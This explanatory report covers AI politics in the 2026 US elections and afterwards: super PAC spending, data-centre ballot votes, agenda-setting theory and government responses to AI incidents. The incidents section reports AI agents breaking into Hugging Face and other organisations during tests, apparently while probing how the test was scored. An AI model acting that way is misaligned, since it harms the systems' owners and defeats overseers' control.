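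Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law. In 2026 he ran in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections), wants light regulation and chose him as its first target. It spent more than $8 million against him. Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards, spent between $13 million and $15 million supporting him, depending on the count.

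Bores lost on 23 June. With 85% of the vote counted, he had 35% to Micah Lasher's 39.1%, according to HR News (2026). Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and also supported a moratorium on building data centres, according to an account on the website of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws. A voter who cared about frontier models therefore had little reason to prefer one man to the other. The industry could claim to have made an example of Bores, but Lasher also had the endorsements of the governor and the retiring incumbent, and a super PAC backed by the former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million on him.

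The attacks may even have helped Bores. Encode AI's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, says Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. But Calvin is on Bores's side, and little-known candidates often rise once a campaign gets going. Still, Bores, a state legislator, finished only four points behind the establishment's choice in a crowded field, and there is no clear sign that his association with AI safety ruined his candidacy.

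The Michigan Senate race comes closer to testing whether catastrophic risk wins votes, because the Democratic candidates raised different AI issues. Transformer's *Do voters care about existential AI risks?* describes their positions before the primary. Mallory McMorrow, a state senator, proposed outside reviews of frontier models before release, a fund for retraining workers and a tax on companies' use of AI. She said the reviews touched on "some more of the existential questions". Abdul El-Sayed focused on how data centres might affect electricity bills, grid reliability and tap water. Haley Stevens, a member of the House, was less critical of the industry.

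El-Sayed won the nomination and then the seat in November. The race is poor evidence that his local complaints beat McMorrow's broader programme, although that would fit the message tests in America and Britain. The candidates differed on much besides AI, and McMorrow announced her plan for jobs before her plan for frontier models, so even she did not ask people to vote mainly on the risk of catastrophe. To find out whether AI affected the result, pollsters would have had to ask primary voters whether they knew the candidates' positions on it and whether those positions mattered to them.

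### Votes on data centres

The local ballot measures avoided most of these difficulties because voters didn't have to rank data centres above inflation or work out which candidate disliked them more. On 3 November the side that wanted to limit development won 40 of 41 contests, according to the count Mills uses from the election reference site Ballotpedia. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped to build them.

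Other totals differ slightly. Hiscott and Hendrycks give 44 of 45 completed counts, and Chen (2026), in *Election results 2026*, gives 46 of 47 for the whole year. Trackers disagreed about which measures concerned data centres, and some published before all the results were in. An early count in Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* still had five measures without a result. All the trackers agree that the exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people, where voters rejected an extra review for industrial projects, including data centres.

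Across the measures, 77% of voters rejected data-centre development, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). Data Center Resistance, a group that opposes the development, estimates that technology companies and their allies spent about 100 times as much as local campaigners. Even if that ratio is exaggerated, the companies' spending evidently did not persuade many voters.

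The measures include permanent bans, temporary bans, and limits on size or consumption. One in Kansas places a ten-year ban on facilities that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). An earlier measure in Port Washington, Wisconsin, required voters' approval for special tax districts worth $10 million or more. Its summary did not mention data centres, and it passed by 66% to 34%, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*.

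Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) objects that 21 of the successful restrictions were in a single state, Ohio. Cato is a libertarian think tank that dislikes bans, but the point is sound. Places also get measures because people there are already angry, and residents rather than officials introduced more than half of these. Opposition is somewhat milder in the rest of the country, but still broad enough to appeal to most politicians. In a CNBC poll reported by Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026), 63% of voters did not want an AI data centre nearby and 13% would support one.

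None of the measures covered catastrophic risk. In the survey reported in Talking Points Memo, when people were asked to explain their opposition in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of electricity and water. Another 13% expressed distrust of AI or the companies behind it, including one person who wanted AI "proven safe" before it was deployed on a massive scale. So only a minority objected to AI itself, and at most some of them were thinking of loss of control.

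People can also oppose a data centre near their home without opposing AI itself. In the CNBC poll, 40% of supporters of Trump's MAGA movement opposed a data centre within ten miles of their home, and 29% supported one. But only 27% wanted AI companies to pause, and nearly 55% wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on rules. Campaigners for a halt therefore can't assume that everyone who opposes a local data centre is an ally.

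Views on AI and views on data centres do overlap. CBS found that voters who expected AI to do more harm than good opposed local data centres, while those who expected it to help were more open to them. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, said in the *Newsweek* discussion that wider anxiety about AI affected how people saw data centres. In Buchanan's focus groups, people called data centres "soulless" and wondered whether they would be used for surveillance. When moderators explained that data centres also run satellite navigation and Netflix, some participants answered that those already worked well enough.

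These votes will slow AI development only if they stop a lot of construction, and estimates of how much they will stop differ. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs warned investors the day after the election that temporary bans could affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data-centre capacity. Tom's Hardware, however, reports that more than 300 earlier local bans had delayed only three developments, with a combined capacity of 2.3 gigawatts, while companies expected to bring 38 gigawatts into service by 2027. Companies can also respond to a ban by building somewhere else.

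### The money on both sides

Leading the Future started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from technology executives and investors, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Big Tech Launches $100 Million pro-AI Super PAC*. Its largest donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. The network wants a single set of national AI rules that would override state laws. It copied the cryptocurrency industry's 2024 method of building a huge fund, punishing a few opponents and giving generously to allies in both parties. By its own account, it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 and began 2026 with $70 million.

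A few months later, two former members of Congress, a Democrat and a Republican, founded Public First to counter Leading the Future. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First's non-profit arm, Public First Action, a gift that HR News dates to February 2026. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that Anthropic forbade the use of its money on elections, though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own. The group can still pay for its other work with Anthropic's money and ask other donors to pay for its campaigns, which limits the effect of the condition. Neither network is hostile to AI. A large part of the contest was between companies and investors who disagree about regulation and have a financial interest in the outcome.

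Sledge found in federal election records that the two networks, Leading the Future and Public First, spent $50.7 million on the primaries. *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*, UA.News' summary of TechCrunch reporting, puts Leading the Future's share at $27.38 million, which leaves about $23 million for Public First. More than half of that $23 million went to Bores. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives a total for the whole election, and a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV Profit gives a larger one.

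| Amount | What it covers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| $27.4 million | Leading the Future, primaries | UA.News |
| $50.7 million | Both networks, primaries | Sledge |
| $79 million | AI super PACs, 68 House and Senate seats, primaries and general election | Stan |
| Over $117 million | Both networks, all midterm spending, including Public First's own figure of $63 million | NDTV Profit |

The largest total is probably so much larger because it includes spending outside congressional races. Leading the Future, for example, spent over $2 million on the Florida governor's race.

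After the primaries, both networks spent little on the races that would decide who controlled Congress. By Sledge's count in late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October, mostly in safe seats, although it still had $34 million. People who study campaign finance told Sledge that the industry had noticed how unpopular it was. Brockman dropped a planned gift of $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected to the campaign against Bores, and another large donor, Ron Conway, said he would not give again.

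Unpopularity doesn't fully explain the retreat, though, because Public First, which argued for the stricter rules voters say they want, retreated even further. By the same date it had spent $1.1 million on the general election. Leading the Future says money does more in primaries, where candidates are less well known and are still forming their views on AI. That would apply equally to both networks. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) also says both have largely withdrawn from most general elections.

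The groups' win rates are weak evidence of who persuaded voters. Leading the Future backed 48 congressional candidates, many of them in seats they could hardly lose, and 41 won, with two races still undecided when Bloomberg counted. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates won. Tomorrow Together, a committee that supports regulation of AI and data centres, won all six races it spent money on. If each of its candidates had an 80% chance of winning without any help, all six would win about a quarter of the time. At 90%, all six would win more than half the time. Candidates with chances like those were not hard to find in a year of large Democratic gains.

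Leading the Future's most expensive effort to win a competitive general-election race failed. Two super PACs linked to it spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won in a state Trump had carried by 18 points. Republicans also lost Senate seats in Texas and Kansas that year, so the nickname may not have caused Graham's defeat.

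Politicians can react to voters' opinions before any votes change. McMorrow attacked Leading the Future on the campaign trail in Michigan even though it had spent nothing on her race. The governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat, both became more sceptical of data centres as the election approached. Byron Donalds, the Republican whom Leading the Future had supported for governor of Florida, came out in favour of the state AI rules that its funders opposed. He had benefited from its advertisements but was not obliged to do anything in return. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members of Congress to be "much more frightened" of the voters than of the industry's money. He may be right, but the industry mainly needs to block laws, which takes fewer allies than passing them.

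### A verdict on Trump, or a panic

Hiscott and Hendrycks report that the industry's side read the election as a verdict on Trump. This reading is largely convincing for the congressional races. By Wiblin's count, Democrats won at least 250 House seats and 56 in the Senate, including one in Kansas, where they had not won a Senate seat in a century. A swing that large needs causes that affect nearly everyone. Voters put corruption and the cost of living ahead of AI, and EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) describes a similar ranking in an AP-NORC survey taken just before the vote. Hashim, whose newsletter *Transformer* covers AI politics closely, concluded that AI decided people's votes only in certain local races and ballot measures.

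Persily saw little partisan pattern in how the places that restricted data centres had voted. If the measures had simply been a way to punish Trump, one would expect his supporters to have defended the construction he wanted. Some did, but they won only in Harwood.

Other opponents of regulation call the alarm a moral panic, a wave of public fear that is far out of proportion to the threat and that the press and politicians help to spread. Some beliefs about data centres do suggest that people's fears go beyond the evidence. One person in the August survey said water and electricity prices had "more than doubled" since a data centre opened nearby. That may be true, but the centre may not be the cause. Persily nevertheless warned against treating complaints about bills, water and pollution as irrational.

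Calling the fear of catastrophic AI risk a panic assumes that the fear is disproportionate, but judging that requires knowing roughly how large the danger is, and experts disagree about it. The polls don't look much like a panic either. Panics usually rise quickly and fade, whereas belief that AI could get out of control was about as common in October 2026 as it had been fourteen months earlier. People who were panicking about AI would also presumably have named it when pollsters asked what mattered most.

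## What warnings and incidents do to the government agenda

The AI incidents of 2026 hardly changed the number of Americans who believed that AI could get out of control, but officials reacted quickly. Eleven weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, the White House had a safety agreement with six technology companies. Governments had also reacted in 2023, before any serious incident, when experts warned of extinction. Long-term AI risk reached the American government's agenda both times, but by early December 2026 Congress had not passed a law on it. Political scientists have three well-known accounts of why governments take up a problem and why they so often drop it.

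### Three accounts of political attention

John Kingdon based *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) on 247 interviews with people in and around the American federal government. He concluded that three processes, which he called streams, develop more or less separately. In the problem stream, officials come to see a condition as needing action. In the policy stream, specialists work on proposals, often for years and often before anyone in power is interested. The politics stream includes elections, changes of government and the public mood. A law becomes possible when all three come together in a policy window, which DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe in a summary of the theory as "an often fleeting opportunity".

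Attention usually moves on before anyone can draft a good law from scratch. Successful advocates therefore "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand" (Kingdon, quoted in Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success*). They may even have written those solutions for a different problem. The chance to act ends when people in power feel they have dealt with the problem, lose office, or try once, fail and give up. On this view, it is hardly too early for campaigners to draft a law on AI, even if it is too early to pass one.

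Kingdon thought that a problem often needs a push before officials notice it. The push could be a disaster, a powerful symbol or a politician's own experience. Thomas Birkland (2018) argues that this is too broad. In *After Disaster* (1997), he had reserved the term "focusing event" for something sudden and fairly rare that does harm or suggests that worse harm could follow. It also has to affect an identifiable place or group, and policymakers and the public have to learn of it at almost the same time.

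A near miss can meet this definition, so a focusing event for AI need not kill anyone. Birkland's comparison of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents suggested that an event helps a cause most when an organised group is ready to use it. Advocates of different policies can all use the same event to strengthen their arguments, so he also questions the idea that events show everyone what the "real" problem is.

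The economist Anthony Downs was more pessimistic. His *Up and down with ecology* (1972) described an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages. At first only experts and a few interest groups are alarmed. Then a dramatic event frightens the public, which also becomes very confident that someone can fix the problem. In the third stage people realise how much a solution would cost, and that the problem comes partly from arrangements that benefit millions of them. In the fourth, interest declines because people are discouraged, frightened or bored, and a newer issue has usually come along. In the last, the problem gets only occasional attention, though more than before the cycle began. A blogger who reproduced much of the article in *Issue-attention cycle* (2018) saw the same pattern in Gallup's polls on the country's most important problem, where the economy is a permanent concern and most other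 issues come and go.

Downs thought the cycle most likely when a minority suffers from a problem, when the majority or some powerful group benefits from its causes, and when the problem isn't exciting enough to hold attention. Local harm from data centres fits these conditions well, since a few towns put up with the noise while people elsewhere use the services. Loss of control over AI fits less well, because nobody is suffering from it yet and it would threaten everyone if it happened. It does fit the second condition, since the cost of preventing it would fall on people who now gain from AI, including anyone whose pension depends on technology shares.

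Governments create agencies and programmes while the public is alarmed, and these usually outlast the alarm. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) tested Downs's idea of the cycle on American government and found that reorganisation was most frequent during or just after a peak in public concern. Downs's own example was the anti-poverty Office of Economic Opportunity, which still existed when he wrote. Congress replaced it with a differently named agency three years later and abolished that one in 1981.

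### What the warnings of 2023 produced

Officials moved fast in 2023. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, announced a global summit on AI safety on 7 June, eight days after the extinction statement. At the summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could do serious and even catastrophic harm. Britain turned a taskforce it had set up that spring into the world's first AI Safety Institute, to test frontier models. The United States announced its own institute, but neither body could force a company to hand over a model.

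The warnings were only one cause of Sunak's announcement. ChatGPT had been released barely six months earlier, and he had already set up the taskforce before the extinction statement came out. He also had political reasons to want Britain at the centre of a new field. This fits Kingdon's theory, in which a policy window requires a willing politician as well as a problem.

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Under a 1950 law on defence production, it required companies to tell the government when they trained a model using more than a set amount of computing power, and to share the results of their safety tests. Much of the order dealt with present harms. Biden told agencies to issue guidance on discrimination by algorithms that landlords and benefit offices use, to develop ways of labelling AI-generated content to make fraud harder, and to study what AI would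 do to jobs. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that the president had found more to worry about after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as the villain. The film would count as a push toward government attention by Kingdon's definition, though not by Birkland's.

Congress gave AI a great deal of attention but passed no comparable law. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate's Democratic majority leader, organised nine closed-door "AI Insight Forums" for senators. According to Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, the resulting report emphasised new funding and contained little about safeguards. Bills on deceptive election material, high-risk AI systems and personal data all failed despite bipartisan support. Schumer blamed Republicans for abandoning negotiations. Hickok and Rotenberg, who had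 objected to the forums at the time, think the secrecy also contributed, because the press and public never learned why the bills were needed.

Governments never adopt some of the policies that reach their agenda, and *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) treats this as a separate puzzle from how policies get there. Kingdon's answer fits 2023 well. When the warnings came, the European Union already had a draft AI Act to amend. American legislators had no agreed text on frontier models, so Biden used a power he already had.

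### The reversal of 2025

A president can revoke a predecessor's executive order. In their July 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal Biden's order on AI, which they said held back innovation and imposed left-wing ideas on the technology. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, ending the sections on dangerous models along with those on bias and jobs.

Three weeks later, on 10 and 11 February, France hosted the next major summit in Paris. The organisers called it the AI Action Summit and devoted much of it to investment and the public benefits of AI. The American vice president, JD Vance, told delegates he had come to talk about opportunity instead of safety. About 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain did not.

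Within days Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would focus on serious risks such as weapons and cyberattacks, and would not work on bias. In June 2025 the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It kept the job of testing models for dangers to national security.

Kingdon's politics stream explains the reversal more simply than Downs's cycle does. A new administration came in with a promise to repeal the order, and no statute prevented it from doing so. Downs's cycle would attribute the reversal to a public that had discovered what safety would cost and lost interest, but there is little sign of that. AI was a minor issue in the 2024 election, concern about it did not collapse afterwards, and the complaints about cost came from politicians and companies.

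Downs was right about the institutions, though. Both institutes survived under new names, with staff who knew how to test models. In December 2026, members of Congress sought to give CAISI some of the strongest powers over AI companies yet proposed, including the power to limit how fast the companies' models improve.

### The incidents of 2026

Trump's policy had begun to change before the summer's incidents. At the start of June 2026 he signed an order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). The law firm Crowell & Moring thought he was reacting to what the newest models could do in computer security. The order requiring Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two models followed on 12 June, a month before the first of the incidents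 that made headlines.

From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. They seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the test's scoring worked.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in September. Meta and Google also disclosed breaches. In Australia, a hearing followed an incident involving the portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

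These incidents meet most of Birkland's definition, since they were sudden, did some harm, and suggested that more capable systems could do much worse. But unlike an earthquake, they became known to policymakers and the public only when companies disclosed them. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it, and OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Anthropic disclosed the earliest of its breaches more than three months after it happened. A company that discovers such an incident can often decide when and how to describe it, which gives it a head start over anyone who wants to use the incident to argue for a law.

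People could also disagree about what had gone wrong. Someone worried about loss of control sees hundreds of agents attacking a company that nobody had told them to attack. A security engineer may see a hole in the test environment that the company running it should have closed. The first view supports government limits on what companies build, while the second supports better internal controls. The White House chose a remedy that fits the second view.

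### What governments did next

The table lists the main official responses, most of them American, up to 4 December 2026.

| Date | Response | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Early September | Senator Josh Hawley opens an investigation of OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack | Inquiry |
| 25 September | The United States announces a channel with China for AI incidents, and a regular dialogue | Voluntary promise |
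| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House accord | Voluntary promise |
| 30 September | An official confirms a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) inquiry into AI companies | Inquiry |
| 4–16 October | Trump creates a task force, which starts work and tells companies to report incidents | Inquiry, with a demand that has no statute behind it |
| November | House members from both parties form a group to assess AI incidents, among other work | Inquiry |
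| 3 December | The White House and the companies set dates for parts of the accord | Voluntary promise |
| Early December | Members of Congress present three bills on frontier models | Binding rules, proposed but not enacted |

Not all of these were reactions to the incidents. Axios reported that the FTC had begun its inquiry before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The FTC enforces existing consumer-protection law and can take companies to court, so its inquiry could lead to binding orders without a new law.

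According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed in the one-page accord to monitor their models during training and use, in areas such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. They also promised controls to stop models from hacking or gaining unauthorized access to systems, as had happened in July. Under this arrangement, which Trump called self-policing, an internal team at each company would check the controls, an outside auditor would check the team's work, and a board committee would review the company's compliance.

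On the same day, he signed an order telling federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that the order put no duties on private parties and had no penalties. The law firm thinks the accord could matter more than its voluntary status suggests, because such commitments can shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. If a model later injured someone, a court might ask why the developer had done less than its competitors promised.

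Trump announced the task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. The members adopted a charter in mid-October (Gold 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). They have 120 days to write a report, so it is due in February 2027. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists its subjects, which include standards for advanced models, civil liberties and the harm that too much regulation could do. Two Democratic members of the House, Lori Trahan and Josh Gottheimer, doubted that the task force would produce lasting protection.

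The task force quickly told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). But one of its tasks under its charter is reportedly to consider whether the law should require companies to report breaches, hacking and attempts to get around safeguards. Until such a law exists, the government depends on companies to report their own failures, as it did in July.

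On 3 December officials met the signatories again. The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. They will only "aim" to have the board committees meet by that date, according to the White House statement in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These dates make the accord easier to check. A company with no auditor on 1 January will clearly have broken its promise, though the accord gives nobody the power to punish it.

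Clayton has compared what he wants for AI with how the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which he used to chair, handle risk. The accord lacks the legal requirements and penalties that support financial regulation. The law requires listed American companies to have their accounts audited, and an executive who knowingly certifies false accounts can go to prison.

The agreement with China is also a promise between governments and requires nothing of companies. The two sides announced it after Trump met Xi Jinping, and planned another exchange by November. The US government calls the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese government's statement calls them the China–U.S. AI Dialogue. A channel for incidents could still be valuable if one country's AI agents attacked the other's computers and its government had to explain quickly that nobody had ordered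 the attack.

Warnings in 2023 led to more requirements for companies than incidents did in 2026. Biden's order required developers of the largest models to report their test results, while Trump's accord is entirely voluntary. This is poor evidence that warnings work better than incidents, because the president had also changed. The administration may also be stricter in practice than on paper. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, write that a bill requiring approval before any advanced model is released would "in effect" formalise the way the administration already works.

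### Whether law needs a disaster

Congress has passed new regulation after incidents that killed nobody. Governments might therefore regulate advanced AI before it kills a lot of people, although people on both sides of the debate sometimes assume they won't. Nobody died when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. Congress had already argued about liability for oil spills for more than a decade, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act seventeen months after the accident. The accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom killed nobody either. The Senate already had a bill on auditing when WorldCom admitted its fraud in June 2002, and President George W. Bush signed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act five weeks later.

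Deaths are not enough to guarantee new legislation either. In December 2012 a gunman killed twenty children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. The following April a proposal to extend background checks on gun buyers got 54 votes in the Senate, six short of what it needed. Its opponents were well organised and had expected this fight for years.

The closest precedent for the incidents of 2026 may be the theft of data on about 147 million Americans from the credit agency Equifax in 2017. It affected far more people than the *Exxon Valdez* did, but Congress passed no general privacy law in response. Most victims could not tell whether the theft had harmed them, and data breaches were already so common that one more was easy to forget. If companies keep disclosing that their AI agents have broken into something, the public may get used to these break-ins too.

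The Hugging Face incident produced no vivid images, such as oil-covered birds, and no sympathetic victims, such as pensioners who had lost their savings. In other respects, the conditions for a law are better than in 2023. Three bills on frontier models are available: the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House; the MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff; and a revised version of Trahan's FRONTIER Act. Hashim and colleagues describe a common design, in which a new regulator in the Commerce Department would have models evaluated and the government could block dangerous ones. The SAFE AI Act would also put government evaluators inside the companies and let CAISI limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. Advocates therefore have solutions at hand, as Kingdon's theory requires.

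They also have organised allies in Congress. The AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, a new House group, has more than two dozen members, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). When an AI system malfunctions, the caucus plans to use its contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies to find out why and advise Congress on how to respond. If this works, legislators will depend less on companies' own accounts of incidents.

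The politics stream is the main obstacle. Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January. They would need at least four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster. If every member voted, overriding a Trump veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, 11 and 31 more than the Democrats have. According to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, Trump has resisted anything that might hold the industry back, and legislators had not yet agreed on what a bill should contain, whether federal rules should override state laws, or even which committees should handle the subject.

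Members of Congress were also busy with other AI problems. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on energy permits that would protect households from paying for data centres' electricity, as Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes. Many members also wanted to add limits on sales of advanced chips to China to the annual defence bill. They already had several texts on chip exports when a scandal broke over Nvidia's Chinese customers and its chief executive's relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence asset. This is close to the sequence Kingdon described, in which solutions are written before the problem arrives. By early December the scandal had taken over much of the news about AI in Congress, and the report WPXI carried had a single sentence about the rogue agents.

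It is too soon to conclude that the incidents have failed to produce a law. Less than five months have passed since the attack on Hugging Face, and the Oil Pollution Act took seventeen months. The accord could delay a law, because legislators who believe that auditors are already at work may feel the problem has been dealt with. It could also speed one up if a company publicly missed its deadlines. Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in January 2027, most of its measures would not take effect until 18 months later, in the summer of 2028. The main exception is that the Commerce Secretary would gain emergency powers to halt a model almost at once.

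## Public campaigns, quiet negotiation and party division

Anyone who wants Congress to pass a law on frontier models has to decide how much to involve the public. Anton Leicht, now a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, has argued in detail for negotiating privately first. His opponents reply that AI companies are strongest in private negotiations. Since 2025, Congress and the White House have tried several times to override state AI laws, which has given the two sides a real political fight to argue about.

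### Leicht's case for quiet

Leicht argues that AI's effects on an economy are hard to see. Slightly higher productivity helps millions of people who never connect it with AI, while an office that replaces its clerks makes the local news. Once voters care about AI, he expects them to blame it for problems that have other causes, including any rise in unemployment. He also expects politicians to attach it to the fights they were already having. His examples are Senator Bernie Sanders, a lifelong critic of corporations who now wants a pause, and Senator Josh Hawley, an opponent of the big technology companies who now attacks AI developers. In his view, how strict the law becomes would then depend more on inflation and the national mood than on what AI models can do.

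This matters most where a policy has to be exact. Someone who wants more support for workers displaced by AI could accept many versions of it. Leicht thinks frontier safety is different, because a roughly right rule can do the opposite of what its supporters intended. For example, if a law made it very hard to release a powerful model, its developer might use it only internally, where outsiders would know less about it.

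A popular movement also finds it hard to change its demands. People join to support a specific demand, and many will see a new one as a betrayal. Leicht points out that a movement formed to stop AI at the level of GPT-4, or to regulate models above a fixed amount of training computation, would already be making an unworkable demand. Road-safety campaigners can move from seat belts to speed limits and count deaths to see whether the change helped. Nobody can measure how far the risk of extinction has fallen, so leaders of an AI movement would struggle to persuade members that a new demand was better.

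Finally, he argues that legislators pay attention to a few thousand angry constituents because they assume many others feel the same way. If they learn that wealthy donors organised those constituents, they may stop treating them as a sign of wider opinion, and may discount people who would have complained anyway. Opponents could also use a protester's worst moment against policy experts with the same donors.

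PauseAI's demand for a halt until developers know how to proceed safely avoids one of these problems, because it contains no technical threshold that could go out of date. But it leaves legislators to decide what counts as safe, and Leicht thinks that decision needs the most care.

One objection to Leicht's plan is that it keeps voters out of a decision that could affect everyone. Leicht says this worries him too, so he would give elected representatives at least until the 2028 presidential election to build a record that voters can judge.

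This answer has two weaknesses. Voters can judge a record only if they know about it, and Leicht suggests that AI companies and their critics coordinate their political spending to keep candidates talking about other things. Donors would then have a lot of influence over how long the public waits. And if loss of control is possible before November 2028, as some researchers believe, voters may judge the record too late to change anything.

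Leicht also tells companies that refusing to compromise gives their critics a good reason to stir up the public. His private negotiations therefore depend partly on the threat of a public campaign, and that threat works only if somebody can run one.

### Who gains when few people are watching

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper examined how France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan regulated hostile takeovers, in which one company buys another against its managers' wishes. Few voters followed the subject. Legislators relied on managers' expertise, much of the work took place in informal committees, and organised managers usually got the rules they wanted. They had less influence over rules on executive pay, because newspapers covered it heavily and politicians feared the voters. Culpepper concluded that business has most influence over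 rules that the public ignores.

*Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, found that the views of middle-income Americans had almost no effect on government policy after accounting for the views of people with high incomes and the positions of major interest groups. Gilens and Page examined 1,779 policy changes that pollsters had asked about between 1981 and 2002, and checked whether the government made each one within four years. Even when 80% of the public wanted a change, the government made it only about 43% of the time.

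Critics mainly object that rich and middle-income Americans usually want the same things, which makes it hard to tell whose views counted. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017) that the two groups were on opposite sides of only 185 of the 1,779 proposals. The rich got their way on 53% of those and middle-income Americans on 47%. Gilens and Page also did not compare issues the public followed with issues it ignored, so their study cannot show that more attention would have helped. Culpepper's work is more directly relevant to AI.

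Lobbying over AI in Brussels looks much as Culpepper would expect. Senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI in 2023, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbyists. Of these, 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics.

Leicht describes a similar pattern in Washington, where the "tech right", his name for the technology investors and executives close to the Trump administration, brings the president expertise and business connections but few votes in the states that decide elections. It therefore has the most influence on subjects most voters ignore, such as cryptocurrency, and he expects it to lose influence as voters pay more attention to AI. But he doesn't want to speed up that loss, because he thinks populists who understand the technology poorly would replace the tech right.

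He also rejects the comparison with tobacco, where poorly funded campaigners needed public anger to beat a rich industry. AI safety advocates, he argues, have money, expertise and access to legislators. Anthropic's $20 million gift to one of their networks is evidence that they have money, but it also shows that some of it comes from a company the rules would cover.

Many advocates believe that politicians' unwillingness to act is now a bigger obstacle than a lack of research. The head of a think tank that briefs officials argued this in a 2026 online essay, while acknowledging a stake in the conclusion. The essay cites a safety rating in which the best AI company scored 35%, and a company that adopted every good practice already in use somewhere in the industry would score 59%. On this view, governments could make companies much safer without waiting for new discoveries. The essay counts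 40 members of Congress, roughly 7%, who have talked publicly about general AI or loss of control, and estimates that AI governance in America has 3.6 researchers for every advocate.

Political will doesn't have to come from voters. The essay is mostly about a few hundred officials and advisers, whom campaigners could reach through repeated private meetings like ControlAI's. Private diplomacy can also make campaigners less precise. The essay describes a joint submission to an international consultation by about ten organisations, most of which had publicly called for limits on dangerous AI. They left out every specific risk, including cyberattacks, for fear of putting officials off.

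### The fight over state laws

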